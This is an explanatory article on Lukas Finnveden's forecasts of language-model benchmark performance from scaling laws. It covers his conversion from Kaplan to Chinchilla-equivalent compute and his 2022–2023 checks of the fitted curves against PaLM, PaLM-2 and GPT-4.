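# Lukas Finnveden's 2023 Check of His GPT-N Benchmark Forecasts Against PaLM-2 and GPT-4

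## The 2020 forecast and how it was made

In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden published a forecast of how quickly language models would improve on standard tests if developers kept building larger versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced that year. He called the post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, where "GPT-N" means GPT-3's hypothetical successors. In April 2022 he added the scores of PaLM, a larger model from Google, in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, and on 30 May 2023 he added Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 in a third post. He later gathered all three posts under the title of the first. Finnveden (2023) describes the follow-ups as checks on how well the extrapolations were holding up.

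Lukas Finnveden has a computer science degree from KTH Royal Institute of Technology, was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and held a fellowship at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to his profile page at the research organisation Forethought. He has since become a research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He was interested in test scores because he hoped they would offer evidence about when AI might transform society.

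### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word (a word averages about 1.4 tokens). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over many positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the right token, and a loss of 1.7 to about 18%.

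Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report training it on 300 billion tokens. Training compute is usually measured in floating point operations, or FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to correct the parameters. For GPT-3 that comes to 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

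Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI also trained a wide range of smaller models and found that loss falls along simple curves. When data and training time are plentiful, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. A formula fitted to predict loss from parameters, tokens or compute is called a scaling law. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which tempts people to extend it.

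These laws predict a model's loss, but not how many trivia questions or reading tests it will get right. Finnveden linked loss to test performance using the scores that Brown and colleagues had published for GPT-3 and seven smaller models of the same family, the smallest with 125 million parameters.

Brown and colleagues tested these models without retraining them for any task. In few-shot testing, the prompt contains several worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by the question. One-shot testing allows one example, and zero-shot testing allows only an instruction. Finnveden used the few-shot scores. He thought a single model that reached human level on nearly all the tests this way would be much more impressive than a model trained specially for one of them, because a few examples give a model little chance to pick up accidental patterns in a particular test.

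### From test scores to curves

Finnveden sorted the tests into 11 categories.

| Category | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Translation | Translate between English and French, German or Romanian |
| Question answering | Recall facts, as in a trivia quiz |
| Common sense reasoning | Choose answers about everyday physics or school science |
| Reading comprehension | Answer questions about a passage |
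| Cloze and completion | Supply the missing last word of a passage, or pick its right ending |
| Winograd | Work out whom or what an ambiguous pronoun refers to |
| SuperGLUE | Pass a standard suite of eight language tests |
| ANLI | Judge whether a hypothesis fits a description |
| Arithmetic | Do short calculations, with numbers of up to five digits |
| Scramble | Put a word's shuffled letters back in order |
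| SAT analogies | Solve word analogies like those in the US college admission test |

Raw scores on these tests are not comparable. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option test and nothing on an open question, and some tests contain faulty or ambiguous items that make 100% unattainable. Finnveden therefore rescaled every score so that guessing is 0 and his estimate of the best possible score is 1. For example, a model that gets 70% on a four-option test with an assumed maximum of 95% has a normalised score of (70 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 0.64.

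The maximum in this formula is Finnveden's judgement. Where a human score existed, he set the maximum about 5% above it. For translation, which is scored with BLEU, a 100-point similarity measure, he found no good data and "somewhat arbitrarily" guessed 55. The choice of maximum can noticeably change the result. On WinoGrande, a two-option pronoun test, Brown and colleagues report 94.0% for humans and 77.7% for GPT-3. GPT-3's result becomes 0.57 with a maximum of 99%, but would be 0.63 with a maximum equal to the human score. The effect is larger near the top of the scale, where "near-optimal" performance is forecast.

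He then averaged within each category and gave the 11 categories equal weight. Brown and colleagues had drawn a similar aggregate that weighted every test equally, and their curve bends sharply upwards at the largest model. Much of that bend came from the arithmetic category, which contains ten tests, compared with a mean of about 4.5 per category. It therefore had about a fifth of the total weight in their aggregate, but only an eleventh in Finnveden's. Weighting the categories equally removes most of the upturn. Finnveden thought this better but "hardly ideal", because SuperGLUE, a whole suite of tests, counts for no more than the single SAT analogies test.

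Model size would have been a misleading horizontal axis because all eight models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. That was 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and fewer than two for GPT-3. The small models had therefore received far more data than compute-efficient training would require, and they performed better than their size alone would suggest. A line drawn through scores against size would start too high and rise too slowly, understating what larger models could do with properly chosen amounts of data.

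Finnveden plotted benchmark scores against loss, reading each model's loss from a chart in the GPT-3 paper. He used the logarithm of loss because the power laws relate it linearly to the logarithms of parameters, data and compute. This let him relabel a trend against log loss as a trend against any of the three.

The method depends on what he called the crucial assumption, that loss is a good proxy for performance on the tests, however a model reached that loss. It would fail if small models trained on a lot of data did systematically better or worse on the tests than large models with little data and the same loss. He was "quite happy" to assume they would not, and expected deviations on single tests to average out. His own data could not test this assumption, because the eight models differed in size but were trained on the same number of tokens. Loss and size therefore changed together,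 and the scores would look the same if size were what mattered.

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on generated mathematics problems and tested them on harder ones. Models with the same training loss did about equally well, whatever their size. This gave some support to Finnveden's forecast, which relied on the same pattern, though problems from one generator are a much narrower domain than his 11 categories.

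On this plot, scores in most categories rose at similar rates and in roughly straight lines, which somewhat surprised him because the tasks are so different. GPT-3 scored about what the trend in the smaller models predicted. The exceptions were arithmetic, scramble and ANLI. On arithmetic and scramble, the smaller models made almost no progress, and then scores rose sharply. Brown and colleagues report a large jump in arithmetic between the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models. On ANLI, every model smaller than GPT-3 stayed at chance, about 33%, and GPT-3 showed progress only in the last of three rounds.

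Finnveden attributed the arithmetic and scramble jumps to the narrowness of the tasks, because a model that learns the trick gets nearly everything right. A reader of the post suggested instead that GPT-3's tokens hide individual digits and letters, so a model must first memorise how tokens are spelled. For ANLI, Finnveden blamed the way the test was built. In each round, workers wrote questions to fool a model trained on questions from earlier rounds, so the test consists of items that language models get wrong.

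Finnveden fitted two kinds of curve because he expected scores to follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, but could not tell where it would level off. A sigmoid rises slowly from chance, then quickly, then flattens near the maximum. Noisy data from the lower part of the curve are a poor guide to when it will flatten, and he had few points beyond the middle.

- Straight lines, for every category except ANLI, arithmetic and scramble. He suspected that these would be too optimistic above 90%, though perhaps decent up to there.
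- Sigmoids running from 0 to 1 with their steepest point fixed at 0.5, for every category except ANLI. He preferred these as a median guess. If anything he expected them to be too pessimistic, because they start to bend soon while the data still looked straight, and progress might stay straight until 80 or 90%.

Finnveden added, "This is really just speculation, though." In the April 2022 post, he wrote that sigmoids had never been that well motivated, that the maximum scores were hunches, and that the weighting of the average was "totally arbitrary".

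### From loss to compute

The fitted curves relate benchmark scores to loss. To estimate the compute needed to reach a given score, Finnveden also needed a law relating loss to compute. Kaplan and colleagues offered two, which give different predictions for large models.

One scaling law gives the lowest loss attainable with a compute budget C, assuming unlimited data and the best choice of model size. This loss falls as C to the power −0.050. The other law, written L(N, D), gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens until more passes through the data no longer improve it.

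Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that the compute law, though it looks like the natural choice, cannot hold indefinitely. On their account, efficient training puts most of any extra compute (C) into a larger model, and the number of tokens grows only as about C to the power 0.26. The amount of data limits how low the loss can go, and with data growing this slowly, that limit falls only as about C to the power −0.03. The loss predicted by the compute law falls faster, so it must eventually drop below the limit.

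Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at around 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, uncertain by an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) in either direction. In January 2020 they described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, published a few months later, used more than a third of that compute, so anyone forecasting its successors had to make an assumption about what happens beyond the crossing.

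Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that models at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text. Henighan and colleagues proposed a less final explanation, based on experiments with small images in which larger models came closer to the data floor in a single pass. They reasoned that models would eventually learn everything they could from the data in one pass. Repetition would then bring no benefit, and performance would follow the data-limited law. They called this a plausible hypothesis and left it for others to test.

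Finnveden adopted it. Beyond roughly 10¹² parameters he assumed that a model goes through its data once, so that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP. The law he used was

L(N, D) = [(N꜀/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D꜀/D]^α_D

where N꜀, D꜀ and the two exponents are constants that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted. For each value of the loss he looked for the combination of N and D that reaches it with the smallest product. The answer is to grow data as N to the power 0.74, which gives

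N ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2 and D ≈ 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71.

A loss of 1.3, for example, requires about 4.2 trillion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together, and then by 6, gives about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 270 times GPT-3's training compute.

Because the exponents in these formulas are large, the compute estimate is sensitive to small errors in the loss. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by only about 10%, and a 1% error in the loss shifts the compute estimate by about a quarter. Finnveden found that an alternative set of constants from the same paper raised his FLOP figures two to five times. His formula also gives about a sixth of the compute that GPT-3 used, which he attributed to GPT-3 being too small to learn everything in one pass. He took that factor of six as a likely limit on how far the method could underestimate costs. A change in the scaling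 law itself could affect his estimates more, and in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla law replaced Kaplan's.

Text is partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, which the formula above does not include. The reducible loss is the part that a larger model or more data could still remove. Finnveden expected scores to keep improving with compute even if the loss curve began to flatten. Similarly, when Henighan and colleagues retrained image-generating models to classify pictures, errors kept falling steadily with model size although the original loss had almost reached its floor.

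### The forecast

Finnveden judged that close-to-optimal scores across the tests would take at least about 3 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, costing around $1 billion in 2020 prices. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, but thought another hundredfold "might do it". If developers simply kept scaling, he thought they would more likely than not get there after 5 to 6 orders of magnitude, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

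His price assumption was 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Putting that and his formulas together shows what the forecast involved:

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Training FLOP | Cost at 2020 prices | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 3 × 10²⁶ | $1.3 billion | 9 trillion | 6 trillion |
| 100,000 times | 3 × 10²⁸ | $130 billion | 130 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 1,000,000 times | 3 × 10²⁹ | $1.3 trillion | 480 trillion | 110 trillion |

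The eight models he started from span about 3 orders of magnitude of training compute, and the central forecast extends 5 to 6 orders of magnitude beyond the largest of them. Finnveden acknowledged that extrapolating this far made the important predictions "quite shaky", but he made them anyway because there was little other evidence to use.

Finnveden also worried about a shortage of training data. By his count, Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held a little over a trillion tokens, a small fraction of what the lower rows of the table require. He looked at other sources, including more of the web, scanned books, video and private email, and concluded that developers with enough money could probably gather at least ten times as much data as Common Crawl held. Poorer data might make training up to ten times more expensive, but better algorithms could offset this. An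 efficiency gain of one or two orders of magnitude within five years would not have surprised him.

After weighing software gains against such bottlenecks, Finnveden lowered his central cost estimate by about one order of magnitude, to roughly $10 billion to $100 billion. He expected cheaper hardware to reduce the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion over the following five to ten years.

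## Converting the models to Chinchilla-equivalent compute

DeepMind's 2022 scaling law is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model DeepMind trained to test it. Finnveden's April 2022 update kept the Kaplan law, though he called this "pretty shaky". In *PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden (2023) switched to the Chinchilla law and redrew the horizontal axis of his graphs before adding any new model.

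### Two ways to divide a compute budget

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. The two laws give different optimal splits between model size and training text. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, summarise the difference using exponents. Under the Kaplan law, the optimal number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the optimal number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Under the Chinchilla law, both grow as the square root of compute. With 100 times more compute, the optimum is about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens under the Kaplan law, but 10 times as many of each under the Chinchilla law.

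DeepMind's team based its scaling law on more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. It trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the model outperformed larger ones trained with similar compute. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter and PaLM on 1.4.

The Chinchilla law also has a different mathematical form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constant E, about 1.69, is the loss that no model can get below. The other two terms measure the loss from having too few parameters and too little data, and their sum is the reducible loss. With the published constants and the best split of compute between parameters and data, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.15, or about 30% for every tenfold increase. The Kaplan law's exponent is only about −0.05, but it applies to the total loss, including E. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language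 Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper that surveys such exponents, attributes the apparent discrepancy to this difference.

Finnveden's 2023 conversion uses parameter and token counts because his old loss values could not be placed directly on the new curve. In the comments on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, he wrote that the two papers' losses were "pretty incomparable". Another commenter explained that loss per token depends on the test text and on how it is split into tokens. Parameter and token counts are easier to compare between the papers.

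### PaLM as a worked example

For PaLM, Finnveden put the model's size and training data straight into the reducible part of the Chinchilla law:

reducible loss = 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

The numbers below are calculated from this formula, not taken from his post. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. The parameter term is 0.042 and the data term is 0.192, so the reducible loss is 0.234. The data term makes up more than four fifths of that loss, so a smaller model trained on more text could reach the same loss with less compute.

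A model reaches a given loss with the least compute when shifting a little compute between parameters and data no longer lowers the loss. That happens when 0.34 times the parameter term equals 0.28 times the data term. For PaLM's reducible loss of 0.234, this gives a model with about 35 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Training it would take 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is PaLM's Chinchilla-equivalent compute. Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train PaLM, which is 3.6 times as much, or 0.56 orders of magnitude more. Finnveden reports that PaLM moved back by about 0.5 orders of magnitude.

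Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla proportions cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scales. They assume the Chinchilla law is correct, so their agreement with the PaLM figure does not test the law. The estimated reduction is small at the scales Kaplan and colleagues studied and grows with compute, but it stays below tenfold across much of the range developers now use.

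### A longer route for the GPT-3 models

Finnveden did not apply the formula directly to the eight GPT-3 models. The smaller ones had trained on far more data than the Kaplan law recommends, and the formula would give them full credit for the extra. He doubted that they deserved it, because they probably lacked the right hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) to make use of so much text. He took a longer route:

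1. Take the loss that the GPT-3 paper reports for the model.
2. Use the Kaplan law to find the smallest combination of parameters and tokens that should reach this loss.
3. Put those two numbers, in place of the model's real ones, into the Chinchilla formula to get a reducible loss.
4. Find the parameters and tokens that reach the same reducible loss most cheaply under the Chinchilla law.
5. Multiply them together, and by 6, to get the Chinchilla-equivalent compute.

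Finnveden says this assumes that the Kaplan law is accurate for models trained the way Kaplan and colleagues trained theirs. It also assumes that the OpenAI and DeepMind teams were about equally good at training models with parameters and tokens in Kaplan's proportions.

He compared these results with the direct formula's. The two methods differ by a factor of about 4 for the smallest model and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself. They roughly agree in between, at around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The choice of method therefore matters most at the lower end of the graph, where it affects the slope of the fitted curves.

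### The forecast moves by a factor of 20

PaLM sits further left on the new axis, and the smaller GPT-3 models sit further right. Finnveden attributes the rightward shift mainly to a change in what the axis means. The old axis showed how much data was needed if training made as many passes over it as were useful, while the new one shows the total number of tokens processed in a single pass.

Both shifts move the points closer together horizontally without changing their heights, so the fitted curves become steeper. On the new axis, the sigmoid for the average of all categories reaches 90% at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of about 10²⁸, a factor of 20 less. That is about 1,600 times GPT-3's training compute, down from about 32,000 times.

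The GPT-3 and PaLM scores were the same in both graphs, so the revision doesn't reflect any new test results. PaLM itself shifts by only about a factor of three. Most of the change comes from extending a steeper curve more than two orders of magnitude beyond the model with the most compute on the graph, which also magnifies any error in the conversion.

A commenter in 2022 had expected an even larger effect. By overlaying and extending charts from the Chinchilla paper, he estimated that performance requiring 10²⁷ FLOP under the Kaplan law would now require 10²⁵. Finnveden replied that the commenter had overlooked the conflict between Kaplan's own laws, which Finnveden's 2020 forecast had already taken into account.

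### How far the coefficients can be trusted

The constants in Finnveden's formula were the ones printed in the Chinchilla paper, and they turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the paper's charts by reading the positions and colours of the dots, then fitted the same equation again. The printed constants fitted these points badly, for two reasons:

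- The paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens this alone inflates the data term by about 13%.
- DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. It averaged the errors over the data points where it should have summed them, and the smaller total made the program treat an unfinished fit as finished. The DeepMind team confirmed this.

The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicts the 20 that the team used for Chinchilla itself and obtained from its two other methods. The refit gives about 20. Repeating the PaLM calculation with each set of constants shows how much this matters for Finnveden's graph:

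| Constants | PaLM's reducible loss | Cheapest equivalent model | Equivalent compute | Shift in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed, used by Finnveden | 0.234 | 35 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.56 |
| Original fit, unrounded | 0.211 | 49 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.46 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.133 | 116 billion parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.24 |

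With the refit, PaLM's training wasted much less compute than Finnveden's graph implies. PaLM still shifts in the same direction, but less than half as far on a logarithmic scale. The effect on the 90% point is harder to work out, because the GPT-3 models would shift too and the curves would need fitting again.

Such errors are hard for readers to catch. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves.

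Later work has mostly supported the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the models' described designs. They refitted the scaling law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters across all models had a larger effect, making the best ratio change with scale.

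Moderate errors in the ratio also have little effect on a model's equivalent compute if the model is near the optimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversion as Finnveden to measure wasted compute, subtracting the smallest budget that would reach a model's loss from the budget its developer used. On the data Meta used to plan Llama 3, one popular fitting method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%, but this wasted only 6.5% of the compute. PaLM's position depends heavily on the constants because PaLM was far from the optimum.

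The form of the equation is a further source of error for such lopsided models. The Chinchilla law adds the parameter and data terms, so the benefit of extra data does not depend on model size. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta on two large sets of training runs and found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss more than their separate effects would predict. The Chinchilla law works well when the two are balanced, but its predictions are off by several per cent when one is very large relative to the other. Their alternative keeps the Chinchilla law's loss floor and raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, as the Kaplan law did. For models well beyond the fitted range, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other set.

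Even with the right equation, the data may not determine the constants well enough for a long extrapolation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the law in the standard way to four real sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. The most and least optimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure does not find the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of 75.

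Finnveden's revised 90% point, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about 850 times the compute used for Chinchilla. It moved by a factor of 20, which is within the range of disagreement that Mlodozeniec and Frei found between equally good fits, so the estimate is much less certain than a single curve makes it look.

### Why the Kaplan law went wrong

Finnveden based his treatment of the GPT-3 models partly on his impression that Kaplan and colleagues had used poor hyperparameters. Later experiments show that this impression was about half right.

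Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. On one of their two datasets, it began at 0.84 and changed as follows:

- Counting the compute used by the model's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, lowered it to 0.71.
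- Shortening the warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate gradually rises, lowered it to 0.60. The original warmup was so long that small models needed extra data just to get through it.
- Tuning the learning rate, batch size and another optimiser setting for each model size lowered it to 0.50, the Chinchilla value.

DeepMind's team had suggested a different cause, that Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the learning rate's gradual decline to the length of each run. Matching them after correcting the warmup moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57.

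Pearce and Song give more weight to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters, which translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers. Because embeddings make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones, where their share is negligible, leaving them out distorts the trend among small models. Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla law over Kaplan's range of model sizes without counting embeddings, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studies networks that communicate in pulses, shows the same effect in a single set of runs, with an exponent of 0.75 using Kaplan's way of counting and 0.56 using Chinchilla's.

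The two explanations are easier to reconcile because they start from different figures. Kaplan's figure was 0.88 before a correction for batch size and 0.73 after it. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure, which leaves less for hyperparameters to account for.

Porian and colleagues also found that better warmup and tuning lowered the loss considerably for small models but only slightly for large ones. This counts against Finnveden's assumption that the two teams were equally good at training. If Kaplan's small models were poorly trained, his conversion gives the small GPT-3 models too much Chinchilla-equivalent compute and places them too far right. The fitted curve would then be too steep and would reach 90% too early.

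### The opposite effect on brain-size forecasts

The Chinchilla law lowered the estimate of compute needed in Finnveden's benchmark forecast but raised it in another well-known method. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed for transformative AI in several ways. In one of them, she assumed that such a system needs about as many parameters as a human brain has synapses, then calculated how much compute it would take to train a model of that size efficiently.

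Finnveden explained the difference in the comments on his 2022 post. A benchmark forecast is for a fixed level of performance, which a model can reach with less compute if parameters and data are better balanced. Cotra's estimate instead starts from a fixed number of parameters, so it rises under the Chinchilla law because each parameter requires more training data.

He measured the effect in his own replica of Cotra's model. For a model with a trillion parameters, he raised the median amount of training data from about 160 billion data points to 21.2 trillion, the Chinchilla paper's recommendation. He also assumed that data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, instead of to that number raised to the power 0.8. For a model with 10¹⁵ parameters, the first change multiplies the data by about 130 and the second by another 4. Together, the changes raised the median compute estimate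 by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, the 5th percentile by about 2 and the 95th by about 3.5.

Finnveden's 2023 revision lowered the benchmark estimate by 1.3 orders of magnitude, so the same discovery moved the two methods' estimates apart by nearly 4 orders of magnitude. The commenter who had estimated a hundredfold saving found a similar gap in 2022 and called it a "huge huge crux". He said that if his estimate was right, he would trust the benchmark method less, because the method would then put the goal only about one order of magnitude away, which he found implausible.

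The increase in Cotra's estimate depends on holding the parameter count fixed. The Chinchilla results also show that a smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one, which gives a forecaster some reason to lower the assumed parameter count. Finnveden's replica did not lower it.

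## PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4 against the fitted curves

Finnveden compared each new model's score, as published by its developer, with the score expected at its position on the compute axis from the curve fitted to earlier models. He described a result as on trend when the two scores were close, which he judged from the graphs without setting a margin of error.

The comparison tests the curve and the compute estimate together. A model can score above the curve because it is better than expected or because its developer used more compute than estimated, and the graph looks the same in both cases. Errors in the compute estimate change the expected score most where the curve is steep, while even a large error changes it little near the top, where the curve flattens.

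### PaLM

For the April 2022 check, Finnveden fitted the curves to the eight GPT-3 models only, so PaLM's scores had no influence on them. Google had not published PaLM's loss. He estimated it from the model's parameters and tokens using the Kaplan law, on which his axis was still based. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* he reports these results:

- SuperGLUE was above trend.
- Common sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on trend.
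- Cloze and completion, Winograd and question answering were below trend.

Performance on ANLI, where the smaller GPT-3 models had stayed at chance, improved impressively. Finnveden did not find this very surprising, given the shape of an S-curve. The average across benchmarks was "amusingly right-on-trend", but he put little weight on it because it counted SuperGLUE no more heavily than Winograd, though he considered SuperGLUE a much more robust benchmark.

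PaLM's training compute was also fairly close to the range of the fitted data. PaLM used about 8 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 0.9 orders of magnitude more, which is smaller than the gap of about 1.1 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the next-largest model in its family. A good fit at PaLM's scale is therefore weak evidence for the 2020 forecast, which extrapolated over 5 to 6 orders of magnitude.

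On the graph, PaLM looks further from GPT-3 than it should. Finnveden explains that GPT-3 slightly underperformed the scaling law, so its measured loss puts it further left than its compute would suggest. PaLM's position comes from the loss that the law predicts. If PaLM also underperformed the law, it belongs further left, where the curve is lower, and its scores would look better against the trend.

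One commenter found the result unsurprising because Google had divided PaLM's compute between parameters and data roughly in the proportions given by the Kaplan law. Another agreed that PaLM continued Kaplan-style scaling. PaLM is therefore a reasonable test of whether the old trend would continue, but not of how a model trained differently would perform.

### PaLM-2

Google did not publish PaLM-2's size or how much text it was trained on. Finnveden used leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) attributed to internal documents. A Google spokesperson declined to comment, though the company had said publicly that PaLM-2 was smaller than PaLM.

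These figures give 10.6 tokens per parameter, about half of what the Chinchilla law recommends. Finnveden set two bounds on PaLM-2's Chinchilla-equivalent compute by keeping one leaked number at a time and choosing the other to give 20 tokens per parameter:

- For the lower bound, keep the 3.6 trillion tokens. The matching model has 180 billion parameters, and training it takes 6 × 180 billion × 3.6 trillion, or 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
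- For the upper bound, keep the 340 billion parameters. The matching amount of text is 6.8 trillion tokens, and training takes 6 × 340 billion × 6.8 trillion, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

To fit new curves that included PaLM-2, Finnveden needed a single compute value, so he multiplied the two leaked numbers by each other and by 6 to get 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using this value assumes that PaLM-2 is as good as a Chinchilla-optimal model with the same compute. The value is also exactly halfway between the bounds on a logarithmic axis.

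Later work on the Chinchilla constants supports Finnveden's compromise. Applying the full conversion used for PaLM to the leaked numbers gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the constants as DeepMind printed them, and about 7.2 × 10²⁴ with the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Both are within Finnveden's bounds, and the corrected figure is within 2% of his compromise. If the leaked numbers are right, PaLM-2's position is more certain than PaLM's, because its ratio of training data to parameters was closer to the optimum.

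Google reported one-shot results for PaLM-2, but the earlier graphs used few-shot scores, which are generally higher. Finnveden therefore redrew the graph with one-shot scores for all the models and fitted the curves to GPT-3 and PaLM.

He found that his comments on PaLM applied about equally well to PaLM-2. For example, SuperGLUE was again above the curve and Winograd below it. Google's technical report shows uneven gains over PaLM. PaLM-2 scored 83.0% on WinoGrande, slightly below PaLM's 83.7%, but the score on the first round of ANLI rose from 52.6% to 73.1%.

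Finnveden offered two reasons for the repeated pattern. The eight GPT-3 models still dominated the fit after he added PaLM, and PaLM-2 was quite similar to PaLM. PaLM-2 was therefore likely to fall below the curve in the same categories as PaLM, so the second check adds less evidence than an independent test would.

PaLM-2 scored slightly better than the average curve predicts if the lower compute bound is right, and slightly worse if the upper bound is right. The bounds differ by a factor of 3.6, so a forecast error smaller than that would not show up in this check.

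### GPT-4

OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training data. Finnveden used an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its training compute from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used in AI. He assumed GPT-4 was as good as a Chinchilla-optimal model trained with that much compute.

Only 4 of the more than 20 benchmarks Finnveden used appear in OpenAI's technical report. He again fitted the curves to GPT-3 and PaLM, this time with few-shot scores, and left out PaLM-2 because Google had not reported few-shot results on all four. The table compares GPT-4's scores with those Brown and colleagues reported for GPT-3.

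| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 against the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, challenge set | Answer multiple-choice school science questions | 51.5% | 96.3% | Above |
| HellaSwag | Pick the right continuation of an everyday scene | 79.3% | 95.3% | As expected |
| WinoGrande | Work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 77.7% | 87.5% | Below |
| DROP | Answer questions about a passage, often with arithmetic | 36.5 | 80.9 | Below |

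DROP is scored from 0 to 100 by how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. GPT-4 more than doubled GPT-3's score but still fell short of the curve, so a "below trend" result can be a large improvement.

The average of the four was right on trend, but Finnveden called the extrapolation very noisy and the benchmarks almost saturated. On ARC and HellaSwag, GPT-4 had only a few points left to gain. When a commenter used the GPT-4 graph to estimate how far away 95% performance was, Finnveden recommended the graph with only GPT-3 and PaLM, which used few-shot scores on all the benchmarks.

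Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute has hardly changed since. Its later list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, based on the number and type of chips, the length of training, and the share of the chips' peak speed that OpenAI probably achieved. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) still used Epoch AI's estimate that training took 90 to 100 days.

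The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is stable but may still be uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how it fills in missing figures, uses GPT-4 as an example of its "speculative" grade because the details of training time and hardware are secondhand. That grade means a 90% interval extending a factor of 31 in either direction. For GPT-4, the interval would run from about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, PaLM's Chinchilla-equivalent compute, to 6.5 × 10²⁶, past the point where Finnveden's average curve reaches 90%. The grade describes whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain, so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade implies. The list of large models gives it the less severe label "low-precision".

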